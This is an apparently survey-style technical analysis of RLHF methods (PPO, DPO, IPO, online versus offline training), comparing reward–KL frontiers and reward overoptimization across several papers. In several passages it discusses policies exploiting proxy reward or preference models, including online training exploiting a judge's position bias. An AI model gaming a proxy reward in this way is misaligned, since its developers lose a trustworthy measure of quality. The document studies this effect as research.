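This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The reward model had the same starting network as the policy and learned from the same pairs as DPO. Those pairs recorded only which response scored higher, so a pair with classifier scores of 0.51 and 0.50 looked the same as one with scores of 0.99 and 0.01. The reward model could therefore learn the order of responses more easily than the size of the differences between them. But DPO also lacked this information, so its absence doesn't by itself explain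 why PPO did worse.

A later experiment on the same task, in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, suggests that the reward model can matter a lot. A judge scored the reviews for positive sentiment.

| Method | Positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.6 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 91.8 |
| DPO | 95.0 |
| PPO with the pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty | 98.3 |

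Ordinary PPO again scored lower than DPO, and PPO with the adjusted reward model scored higher than both. However, that version also dropped the KL penalty, and the comparison did not match the models on KL. Its higher score may have come partly from moving further from the reference model, so the result doesn't show that a better reward model would have made PPO score higher than DPO at equal KL.

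### What PPO-GT rules out

PPO-GT had no learned reward model, yet its frontier was still below DPO's. A weak reward model can't explain that.

The result is striking because a perfectly optimized PPO-GT could not have lost. Policies at the same KL have the same penalty, so the policy that maximizes the true reward minus β times KL also has the highest true reward possible at its KL.

Both methods trained the same network, so PPO could in principle have reached any policy that DPO found. DPO's higher reward at equal KL means the PPO-GT runs did not reach the best policy available to them. Random variation and differences between training and test prompts could explain a small gap, but Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO's frontier as the most efficient by far.

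Most of the gap between DPO and PPO-GT must therefore come from how well PPO optimized its objective. Poor optimization probably also lowered the reward of ordinary PPO, which used the same modifications as the researchers' tuned PPO-GT. A poor reward model may have lowered it further, but the paper shows the frontiers only as a plot and doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

Other evidence points to imperfect optimization. PPO fell well short of the theoretical frontier in later experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that best-of-n often beats RL methods on reward-KL curves.

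The DPO paper suggests that PPO might struggle because it has to measure how good a response's score is for its prompt. A score of 0.6 is good for a review that begins "This dreadful film" and poor for one that begins "A wonderful". Without a baseline for each prompt, these differences add noise to PPO's updates. PPO can train a second network, called a value function, to predict the baseline, but this network can also be hard to train. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the baseline cancels. This explanation fits the result, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test it by changing PPO's baseline and measuring the effect.

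### How well did they tune PPO?

Rafailov and colleagues used two versions of PPO-GT. One was an off-the-shelf implementation with a library's default settings. It isn't entirely clear which library they used, because the main text cites trlx while the appendix names TRL. For the other version, they normalized the rewards, tuned further settings and used batches of 1,024 samples per PPO step. They applied the same changes to ordinary PPO.

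If either method received extra effort, it was PPO, which got more than a single run with default settings. DPO had almost no tuning beyond β. Its other settings were a batch size of 64, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a short warm-up.

That doesn't show that PPO was close to its best, because PPO has many more settings to get right. The appendix omits PPO's learning rate, the details of how its value function was trained, and the number of configurations tried. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) later identified large batches, advantage normalization and a slowly updated reference model as the main factors in PPO's performance. The tuned PPO in the DPO paper used large batches, but the paper doesn't mention the other two.

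The 2023 result therefore shows only that, on an easy task with clean labels, DPO with little tuning achieved higher reward at the same KL divergence than the PPO implementations its inventors tried. That is useful to a developer with limited time for tuning, but it doesn't establish that DPO would beat a well-optimized PPO.

### Later versions of the experiment

Two other groups repeated the comparison with PPO trained on the true classifier reward, and they reached opposite results.

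In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) stayed close to the original setup, using GPT-2-large, the same classifier and the original DPO code, with β fixed at 0.1. They ran two versions of PPO from the trlx library, one with the penalty in the reward and one with it in the loss, using four penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.3. DPO's frontier was above those of both PPO versions.

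This confirms that the PPO-GT result did not depend on one team's code, but it isn't a test against a stronger PPO. The KL penalty may even have hurt the PPO baseline. Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that they estimated the penalty with a general form of K3. When Shah and colleagues subtracted K3 from the reward, training collapsed. The same problem may not have occurred on this task, and DPO also beat Wang and colleagues' PPO with the penalty in the loss, where K3 had been stable.

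*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) changed more of the setup, using a smaller GPT-2 model, a different sentiment classifier and 5,000 training prompts. Its 32 PPO runs used trlx's default settings and covered 16 penalty weights from 0.005 to 5, with two seeds each. Its 33 DPO runs covered 11 values of β from 0.01 to 5, with three seeds each.

They pooled the models from all the fine-tuning methods and found the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beat on both KL and quality. They measured quality by the average classifier score and by the win rate, which is how often a model's response scored higher than one from the reference policy.

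| Method | Share of front, average reward | Share of front, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n (their new method) | 50% | 50% |
| PPO on the true reward | 33% | 4% |
| DPO | 10% | 42% |
| BoNBoN (another method that imitates best-of-n) | 7% | 4% |

PPO had a higher average reward than DPO but a much lower win rate. Amini and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrastive loss may explain the difference. DPO trains on which of two responses is better, which is also what a win rate measures, while PPO trains on the score itself. A response that scores 0.91 against 0.90 counts as a full win but adds only 0.01 to the average. In this experiment, each method did better on the measure closer to its training signal.

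The original experiment also used average reward, the measure on which PPO led here, so the two results conflict. PPO reversed the order without special tuning. Several differences could explain the reversal, including the smaller model, the much wider range of PPO penalties and the smaller number of DPO comparisons (about 60,000 instead of 150,000). However, DPO trained on six responses per prompt, which Amini and colleagues acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage.

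A method's share of the Pareto front is also a rough measure. It counts models and doesn't show how far one method's curve lies above another's, so a method can gain a large share by placing many runs in one narrow range of KL. The front can't show overoptimization either. It excludes any model with more KL and less reward than another model, so it never turns down, even if every method's quality eventually falls.

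Other papers from 2024 used similar frontiers to promote new methods. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that its method, EXO, earned more true reward than PPO and DPO at the same KL. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), two modified versions of DPO beat the original on the IMDb task. So DPO had the best frontier of the methods tested in 2023, but not the best achievable one.

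*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still uses the IMDb experiment, with GPT-2-large and the original classifier, to study which comparisons are most useful for training DPO. But no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2023 frontier comparison with a more carefully tuned PPO.

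## Do online methods beat offline ones at the same KL divergence?

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, so comparing them directly can't show which difference causes a gap in quality. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, by Yunhao Tang, Daniel Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, concentrates on one difference, the source of the responses. The researchers kept the loss the same and trained models either on a fixed dataset or on fresh responses from the current model. They compared the results at matched KL, then ran further experiments to look for the cause of the gap.

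### The same loss with two sources of responses

Both arms of the experiment use IPO, the squared loss that sets a target for h, the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. The offline arm trains on the responses in the dataset. In the online arm, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a learned preference model picks the better one, and training applies the same loss to the new pair.

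Tang and colleagues left PPO out of the experiment because it relies on fresh samples and has no obvious offline version, and because IPO avoids the complication of training a value function. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced online IPO and proved that its average update matches that of a policy learning to beat a copy of itself, with a KL penalty. That makes online IPO more like RL than offline IPO is. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also places online preference methods between offline ones and reward-driven RL.

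Online methods can still differ a lot from one another. In a summarization experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, an AI judge preferred online IPO's summaries to those of a policy-gradient RL method 79 percent of the time. They didn't match the models on KL, and they chose the IPO checkpoint by its win rate against that RL model. Even so, a difference this large is a reason not to assume that results for online IPO also hold for PPO.

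Tang and colleagues adapted the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They used four public datasets of human preferences: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers side by side. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model on the human labels and used it to relabel the training pairs. They trained the offline policies directly on the relabeled pairs. For the online policies, they trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge the policies' new responses. The proxy models and the policies each had 770 million parameters.

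A reward model scores each response separately, while a preference model reads both together. The preference models slightly favored whichever response came first, and online training readily exploited that bias. Tang and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and used the difference between the two results to decide which response was better.

Both arms start from the same preference labels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online learner has the advantage of receiving the true reward for whatever it tries. Here its feedback comes from a proxy that learned the gold model's preferences only from those labels, so it wasn't obvious in advance that online training would help. The online arm uses more computation, because it has to generate and judge responses, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

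The reference policy was fine-tuned on all four datasets, including both the preferred and rejected responses, so it could already write responses much like those in the preference pairs.

For each checkpoint, the researchers estimated KL from 256 training prompts with one response each. The paper prints the ratio in its KL formula upside down (it should be π/π_ref), but its estimator is correct and is the same next-token method that Amini and colleagues later recommended. With 256 prompts, the error that Amini's group measured on GPT-2 would be about 0.16 nats, plus some error from the choice of prompts.

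The gold score was a win rate over 2,048 prompts. For each prompt, the gold model compared the policy's response with one from a fixed opponent trained with online IPO directly against the gold model. With that many prompts, the sampling error of a single win rate is about one percentage point.

### What the curves show

On all four tasks, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell for both online and offline methods, so online training did not prevent overoptimization. One likely reason is that the proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

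The online arm generally had a higher win rate than the offline arm at the same KL, and its peak win rate was higher on every task. The gap was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness. Tang and colleagues plot the curves but don't list the win rates or KL values at the peaks. They call the gap statistically significant but report no test.

These results support two of the four meanings of "degrades more severely".

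| Meaning | Does offline IPO do worse? |
|---|---|
| Lower gold score at a given KL | Yes, at most KL levels |
| Lower peak | Yes, on all four tasks |
| Earlier peak | Not established, since the paper does not compare peak KL |
| Larger fall after the peak | Not established, since the paper does not measure the fall |

A method can have a higher win rate at every KL divergence and still decline faster after its peak. Suppose the online win rate peaks at 50 percent and falls to 35 percent over the next 10 nats, while the offline win rate peaks at 30 percent and falls to 25 percent over the same distance. The online model is better throughout, but it loses three times as many points.

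Later papers have blurred this distinction. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites the DeepMind experiments as showing that offline methods undergo "a larger degree of degradation", but elsewhere describes the finding more accurately, as a better trade-off between KL and performance for online methods.

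Online IPO's higher peak quality is the more informative of the two supported results, because changes that increase KL divergence without affecting quality can't alter the height of the peak. A developer who can reliably find the best checkpoint would therefore have done better with online IPO on these tasks. The experiment doesn't show which method is safer for a developer who can't tell when quality has peaked.

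### How fair was the comparison?

The two arms did not receive the same amount of tuning.

| Setting | Online arm | Offline arm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Training steps | 4,000 | 4,000 or 20,000 |

In these experiments, β takes the place of τ in the original IPO loss, so the target for h is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1.

The online arm had the higher peak even though the comparison favored the offline arm. The online arm used one fixed configuration, while the offline results pooled up to 18. Adding configurations can only raise the upper edge of a set of points, and a larger set has more chances to include a lucky evaluation.

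However, the default settings may have suited online training from the start. Tang and colleagues took them partly from earlier work on online preference learning, including a paper by Calandriello and colleagues, who had tuned extensively on summarization. Summarization is also one of the two tasks with the largest gap. But this can't fully explain the gap, which was also large on helpfulness, where Tang and colleagues did no such tuning for the online arm.

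In the earlier paper, Calandriello and colleagues got their best online IPO results at τ = 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, each ten times the default that Tang and colleagues used. The online arm may therefore have had room to improve. The offline arm may have too, since its sweep included no β below 0.1 and no learning rate above 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The starting model is another possible source of bias. In an appendix, Calandriello and colleagues warn that their setup "favours tremendously online methods" because the reference policy could already write good summaries. Online training then has good responses to learn from at the first step. The DeepMind comparison shares this feature, and Tang and colleagues leave the effect of a better or worse reference policy to future work. A weak reference policy might seldom produce a response worth reinforcing, in which case a fixed dataset of good answers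 could be more useful.

Tang and colleagues removed another bias of the earlier experiments by drawing the prompts for online and offline methods from the same dataset. Calandriello and colleagues had trained their online methods on prompts from a news dataset and evaluated on the same kind of prompt, but their human preference pairs came from Reddit posts.

The choice of opponent could also affect the result, because the opponent was trained online. A gold model that reads two responses together can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case changing the opponent could change the order of the policies. If the gold model's preferences were consistent, a strong opponent would mainly lower every win rate. The online policies may also have resembled the opponent in style, and it's unclear whether that would help or hurt them. Repeating the evaluation against an offline-trained opponent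 would be a simple check.

All prompts came from the training split, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on new prompts. This may have favored the online arm, which was trained on its own responses to the prompts used in the evaluation, while the offline arm was trained only on the responses in the dataset. However, the offline arm had the advantage of labels that came directly from the gold model, while the online arm was trained using the proxy, which imitates the gold model imperfectly.

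None of these concerns clearly reverses the result, but they limit how far it extends. The evidence covers only familiar prompts, a reference policy whose outputs already resemble the dataset, and models that were small even by 2024 standards.

### Replaying the online data in a different order

An online run produces many more responses than the original dataset contains, and this variety could explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels. Training a new model on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware. They then trained offline on the shuffled pairs and pooled the results from several learning rates and values of β.

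Shuffling removed most of the benefit. On most tasks, the trade-off between KL and win rate was little better than with the original offline dataset. On Chat Arena, however, the results were much closer to those of the online arm.

The shuffled data contained the same responses and labels as the online run, so neither the variety of the responses nor the use of a learned preference model can explain the whole gap on the other tasks. Shuffling changed when the policy saw each pair. In the online run, the current policy generated each pair. After shuffling, a policy that had barely moved from the reference policy might train on responses from the end of the online run.

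The training data doesn't have to match the current policy exactly. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data slightly, performance at a given KL stayed about the same, and it dropped only with heavier shuffling. An online system could therefore probably use responses from a slightly outdated copy of the policy without losing much performance.

The IPO loss itself suggests a reason why timing matters. Apart from a constant, it expands to

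$$h^2-\frac{h}{\tau}$$

The second term rewards a larger gap in favor of the preferred response, and the first limits drift. Nguyen and colleagues, building on *Generalized Preference Optimization*, explain that the squared term acts as a true KL penalty only if both responses come from the current policy. In that case, holding the sampled responses fixed while taking the gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[\nabla h^2\right]=4\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

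With fixed pairs, this equality fails once the policy has moved. The squared term then controls only the gap between two dataset responses. If the probabilities of both fall by the same factor, h and the loss stay the same, but the lost probability must go to other responses that nobody has judged.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a remedy on a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to write summaries. They weighted each offline pair based on how likely its two responses were under the current policy compared with the reference policy, and limited extreme weights. At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or stayed flat, at a much lower KL.

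This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. As training continued, the weights shrank and the updates became weaker, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping. The benefit could have come from the weaker updates, a better approximation of the KL penalty, or both. The experiment had no online arm, so it can't show how much of the online advantage the weighting recovers.

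### Better responses did not make better training data

Another possible explanation is that the offline responses were too poor to learn from. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, to write both responses in every pair. The gold model labeled the new pairs. The researchers then trained offline on them for 20,000 steps, starting from the same reference policy as before and trying several learning rates.

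The resulting policies improved only slightly on the reference policy, and their win rates stayed low. They performed far worse than the policy that generated their training data.

Part of the reason may be that IPO trains the policy on the relative probabilities of two responses and doesn't directly train it to imitate either one. If both responses are excellent but unlikely under the reference policy, the loss can reach its target by changing the ratio of their probabilities while both remain rare, so the policy still produces its usual responses most of the time.

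Tang and colleagues point out that IPO's theory predicts a better outcome, because it treats the optimal policy as an improvement on whichever policy generated the data. But the theory assumes that the dataset covers every possible response, and a strong, specialized policy produces only a narrow range of them.

In this experiment, preference pairs made from the strongest available model's responses gave worse results than the original dataset. This matters for choosing data because a developer might expect such pairs to be the best.

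### Classification accuracy and response quality

A policy trained on preference pairs can also classify them. It classifies a pair correctly if h is positive, meaning that it has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Offline policies might write worse responses because they classify less accurately than a separate preference model.

The results supported the first half of this hypothesis. The proxy preference models reached training accuracies of about 70 to 90 percent, while the offline policies peaked at around 70 percent. On pairs from the online run, the proxy was also generally more accurate than both the online and offline policies.

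But policies that classified preference pairs more accurately did not write better responses. Online policies classified the original pairs with slightly under 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, even though they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among checkpoints of the offline policies, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation. The accuracy figures came from samples of 256 pairs, with an error of about three percentage points, and the comparison with win rate used a single run of each method. This is enough evidence to show the contrast between online and offline policies, but not to rule out a weak correlation between accuracy and win rate.

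In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and compared its accuracy with its win rate as its weights moved away from their starting values. Both rose at first, but further away, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. If the relationship is positive early in training and negative later, a whole run could show little overall correlation, as in the DeepMind experiment.

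The two papers measure slightly different things. Chen and colleagues counted a pair as correct if the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, without adjusting for the reference policy. They also measured distance in the model's weights instead of in nats. Still, both results are reasons not to use accuracy on a fixed set of pairs to choose a checkpoint. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, even the loss on held-out pairs was still improving when the win rate began to fall.

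*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a reason for this mismatch. Accuracy on a fixed dataset doesn't measure how likely the model is to write the responses in it, so a model can rank two responses correctly and produce neither of them.

In the DeepMind experiment, the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during both online and offline training, and the fall was steeper offline. Offline training often widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses by making both less likely, but the rejected ones more so. It therefore affects what the model writes indirectly, while online training works on responses the policy is already likely to produce.

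The online policies were not close to optimal either. If the gold preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula, an ideal policy would classify every pair correctly, including pairs of its own responses. None of the trained policies, online or offline, classified pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

### A simpler loss and larger policies

Tang and colleagues checked whether the gap was specific to IPO by repeating the comparison on three tasks with a simpler loss, which fine-tunes the policy only on the better response in each pair. Online training still gave the better trade-off on two of the tasks. On the third, Chat Arena, there was little difference, and offline training did slightly better at high KL.

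With this loss, offline training on the shuffled online data roughly matched online training over the range of KL that the runs reached, whereas with IPO the same kind of data had mostly failed to help. Imitating good responses seems to depend less on when they appear in training, perhaps because the loss raises their probability directly. The cause of the online advantage therefore depends on the loss. Under IPO, the match between the data and the current policy appears to matter most, while under simple imitation, the variety and quality of the responses may explain most of the advantage.

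The researchers also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on three tasks, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. In their plot comparing the smallest policies with the 3-billion-parameter ones, the larger policies tended to peak higher, at a similar KL. The KL values aren't strictly comparable between sizes, because each size started from its own reference policy. Both sizes still overoptimized, which fits the view that the proxy was the bottleneck.

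Larger policies gained more from the shuffled online data, and on two of the three tasks this brought offline training much closer to online training. The gap narrowed more slowly with the original offline data. Tang and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to close the gap.

That conclusion is less secure than the main result. Because computing power was limited, the researchers used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger models. They estimated the KL of the 3-billion-parameter models from only 32 prompts, which makes the sampling error almost three times as large as with 256. They also defined each method's best performance as the 90th percentile of its results. If a sweep includes many poor settings, this measure can fall well below the best result, which could put the offline methods at a disadvantage.

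### Data close to the reference policy

The last experiment varied the source of the offline pairs more systematically. Some pairs included responses from the online policy after 800 steps, when it had moved less than it had by step 4,000. The gold model labeled all the pairs.

| Source of the two responses | Offline result |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | Hard to beat |
| Reference policy and online policy at step 800 | Similar overall to the original dataset, with the better choice depending on the task |
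| Online policy at steps 800 and 4,000 | Worse than pairs that include the reference policy |
| Online policy at step 4,000, for both responses | Little improvement on the reference policy |

Having at least one response in each pair come from the reference policy, or something close to it, mattered more than having a large difference in quality between the two responses. A large difference did not help by itself. The original dataset also contains responses close to the reference policy's, because the reference policy had trained on them.

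Tang and colleagues conclude that data closer to the policy improves offline learning. The evidence is stronger that data far from the starting policy harms offline learning. None of the new datasets consistently beat the original, which still gave worse results than online training.

These findings are compatible if data close to the reference policy suits the start of training, when the policy is still close to it, but becomes less suitable as the policy moves away. After that, only new responses will match the policy closely. A developer could collect them in batches, since slightly outdated data did little harm in the shuffling experiment. Tang and colleagues note that offline training with a regularly updated dataset is in effect online training.

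Newer work suggests that changing the loss may make fresh responses less necessary. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual responses labeled good or bad. With the same number of training examples, the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The online advantage also appears, then, in a larger and more recent model than those in the DeepMind experiment. However, the reward model that had labeled the offline data also labeled the new responses, so the online versions received additional feedback from it.

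Liu and colleagues then made two changes to the offline losses. They repeatedly replaced the reference model with the policy from the previous training step, and they limited how much the probability ratio of any single token could affect the loss. With both changes, offline training matched the win rates of online training. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, but neither change was enough alone.

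The method still needed suitable data. A response's average log-probability per token under the starting model was a good predictor of whether it would be useful. Results were significantly worse with the quarter of the data that scored lowest, where the typical probability per token was between about 36 and 70 percent. This agrees with the DeepMind finding that offline data should stay close to the starting policy.

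Liu and colleagues equalized the number of examples rather than KL, so their results don't show that the modified offline methods match online ones at equal KL. A reference model that moves with the policy no longer keeps the policy near its starting point. The modified methods may therefore have reached the same win rate by drifting further, and only measuring KL from the original model would show whether they did.

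## Do offline methods decline in the same way as reward-model RL?

The DeepMind comparison left open whether offline methods lose more quality after their peak than online ones. Later papers often cite another 2024 experiment on this point, by Rafailov and colleagues, who describe "similar degradation patterns" in direct alignment and reward-model RL. However, they trained models only with DPO, IPO and SLiC, not PPO. For RL, they relied on a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO, which also fit the offline results. The experiment's implications for PPO therefore depend on what curves that formula can represent.

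### Sixty-three runs on one summarization task

The researchers used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned three models from Pythia, an open family of research models, and used each as a reference policy. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers then trained each model with each of the three losses at seven values of β, for one pass through the data (one epoch).

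To measure quality, they generated summaries for 256 held-out posts and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each was better than the dataset's summary. They measured KL divergence on the same posts and saved checkpoints both during training and at the end.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak constraint, the win rate usually peaked within the first 23,000 pairs, a quarter of the epoch.

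The timing of the best checkpoints partly reflects the training schedule. With 128 pairs per step, an epoch lasts about 720 steps, and the learning rate rose gradually over the first 150. They came around the time the learning rate reached its full value, and a different learning rate would probably have moved them. Plotting quality against KL avoids much of this problem.

Each configuration ran only once, and a win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip in a single run could be noise. The overall rise and fall is more convincing because it recurred across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also produced this pattern with a different model (Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters) and dataset (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues). Length doesn't fully explain the pattern, because a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with a length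 penalty still overoptimized.

The pattern also held for forward KL, which Rafailov and colleagues approximated from the preferred summaries in held-out data. The reference policy had trained on such summaries, so they resemble its own output, and a fall in their average log-ratio roughly tracks a rise in forward KL. As these summaries became less likely, the win rate first rose and later fell. A falling probability for preferred responses is therefore not a warning sign by itself. Some researchers still try to correct it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, for example, examines losses with an extra term that keeps the total probability of the two responses in a pair from falling.

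### IPO and larger models declined less

Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and SLiC, which behaved much like each other. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Part of this advantage may come from IPO drifting less at the same β, since a run that stops near its peak performance ends before any decline. *Generalized Preference Optimization* also suggests this, because it finds a shared peak KL. IPO may be safer at a given β but no better at a given KL divergence.

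Comparisons between model sizes have a similar problem. The 1-billion-parameter models began to lose quality almost immediately, but they also drifted furthest from their reference policy. As in the DeepMind experiment, each size had its own reference policy, so KL values aren't strictly comparable between sizes.

The effect of model size offers one indirect parallel with RL. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Making the reward model larger did help. In direct alignment, the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The improvement with size in the offline experiment could be the same benefit that RL gets from a larger reward model, although the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger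 reward model.

### What the RL formula can express

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score of their PPO runs followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over the reference policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both papers call these constants α and β, but this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.

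The curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b log d, equals zero. Calling that point d*, and substituting it back into the formula for the height, gives

$$d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right),\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

Now measure distance as a multiple of the peak distance, u = d/d*, and divide the gain by its peak value. Since a/b = 1 + log d*, both constants disappear:

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)}=u\,(1-\log u)$$

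Curves of this form differ only in the position and height of their peak. Doubling the KL multiplies d by √2, so at twice the KL where the gain peaks, a model has about 92 percent of its peak gain. At four times that KL it has about 61 percent, and at e² times (about 7.4) its gain over the reference policy is zero.

This severely limits what fitting the formula can show about PPO and DPO. Even if one method loses a larger share of its gain than the other, both fitted curves will show a loss of 39 percent at four times the peak KL, because the formula allows no other value. The difference would appear only as a worse fit, or as a distorted estimate of where and how high that method peaks.

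The fall per nat can still differ between methods, but only because their peaks differ in position or height. Suppose two methods have equal peak gains, but one peaks at 4 nats and the other at 16. Twelve nats past its peak, the first is at four times its peak KL and has lost 39 percent of its gain, while the second is at 1.75 times its peak KL and has lost 5 percent. The first method is much worse by the report's fourth meaning of "degrades more severely", but under the formula this is entirely due to its earlier peak.

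### How strongly do the data favor that formula?

Rafailov and colleagues compared the RL formula with two quadratics, one in KL and one in d, the square root of KL. The RL formula had half the typical error of the quadratic in KL but fit only about as well as the quadratic in d.

The second result matters more here, because a quadratic in d is the form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling:

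$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

This curve becomes u(2 − u) when scaled to its own peak. The table shows how much of the peak gain remains under each formula, assuming zero gain at zero KL.

| KL as a multiple of peak KL | RL formula | Quadratic in d (best-of-n) | Quadratic in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 0% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% | −800% |

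The offline results clearly favor a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly in KL, which both formulas based on d provide, but they don't show that offline methods decline like PPO rather than like best-of-n. At four times the peak KL, the PPO formula leaves most of the gain and the best-of-n formula leaves none. If both fit equally well, the runs may have had too few checkpoints far beyond the peak, or too much noise, to tell them apart. Different fitted peak positions could also have hidden some of the difference between the formulas. In any case, the data constrain the curve least far beyond the peak, where a steeper decline would appear.

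A more flexible formula could detect a difference in shape. Gao and colleagues also tried

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d^{\gamma})$$

in which the third constant, γ, controls how fast the gain falls away. At γ = 1 this is the best-of-n formula, and as γ approaches zero its shape approaches the RL formula. In between, at γ = 0.5, it leaves 34 percent of the peak gain at four times the peak KL. Their best fits for PPO had small values of γ, so they chose the simpler formula. Fitting γ separately to PPO and DPO runs from one experiment would allow the two methods to lose different shares of their gains.

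### The win rate at zero KL

The RL formula gives zero at zero KL. This was correct for Gao and colleagues, who shifted their gold scores so that the reference policy averaged zero. A win rate against the dataset's summaries starts above zero, because the reference policy already wins some of those comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues replace the gold score with the win rate and mention no adjustment for this.

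If they fitted the raw win rates, the curve starts at an impossible 0 percent. The formula is infinitely steep at the origin, a flaw that Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and the curve reaches a third of its peak height at only 1 percent of the peak KL. The mistake would therefore be hard to see on a plot without checkpoints very close to the reference policy.

The starting point changes what a good fit would mean. Suppose the reference policy wins 30 percent of comparisons and the best checkpoint wins 60 percent.

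| Fitted quantity | Win rate at four times the peak KL | Share of the 30-point gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the reference policy | 48% | 61% |
| Raw win rate | 37% | 23% |

With these numbers, a close fit to raw win rates would mean that the offline method had lost far more of its improvement than the RL formula predicts for PPO. The same plotted curve could therefore indicate a similar decline or a much steeper one, depending on an adjustment that the paper does not state.

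### Why the two papers' constants can't be compared

Comparing the fitted constants from both papers would not settle which method peaks later or higher, because the experiments differ in almost everything besides the training method. Rafailov and colleagues also don't list their constants.

| | Gao and colleagues | Rafailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | GPT-3 models, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters | Pythia models, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters |
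| Task | Many kinds of instruction | Summaries of Reddit posts |
| Preference labels | From the gold model | From human raters |
| Quality measure | Gold reward-model score | GPT-4 win rate against the dataset's summaries |
| Score at zero KL | Zero | The reference policy's own win rate |

A change of units alone would do limited harm, because it changes the peak's height but not its position. For example, multiplying every gold score by ten also multiplies a and b by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

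But a win rate can't exceed 100 percent, so it compresses differences in reward score between very good models. Suppose a model's score advantage over its opponent is 0 at the start, 2 at the peak and 1 at the end of training. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these into win rates of 50, 88 and 73 percent. The model has lost half of its gain in score but only 39 percent of its gain in win rate. A method measured by win rate can therefore seem to decline more gently than one measured by reward, even if their responses deteriorate equally.

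Comparing peak positions avoids the problem of units but not the other differences. Longer responses accumulate more KL, and different models and datasets can move the peak. RL also has no single standard curve to compare with. In their PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same coefficient *a* for reward models of different sizes, but *b* changed with size, which moved the peak. DPO could therefore seem to peak earlier or later than PPO, depending on which reward model's PPO curve is used.

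The experiments also differ in whether the labels and final scores came from the same source. The gold model supplied both in the PPO experiment, while the offline experiment used human labels and a GPT-4 judge. If GPT-4's judgments differ from the human raters', a policy's win rate could fall even if it learned the human preferences correctly.

### What later experiments add

Nguyen and colleagues used one gold reward model both to label the summaries and to judge the results, and DPO still declined. Versions of DPO with a length penalty or an added term for imitating good answers declined too. An offline method can therefore overoptimize without any disagreement between human raters and an AI judge. The researchers averaged their training curves over three random seeds, which makes a chance result less likely.

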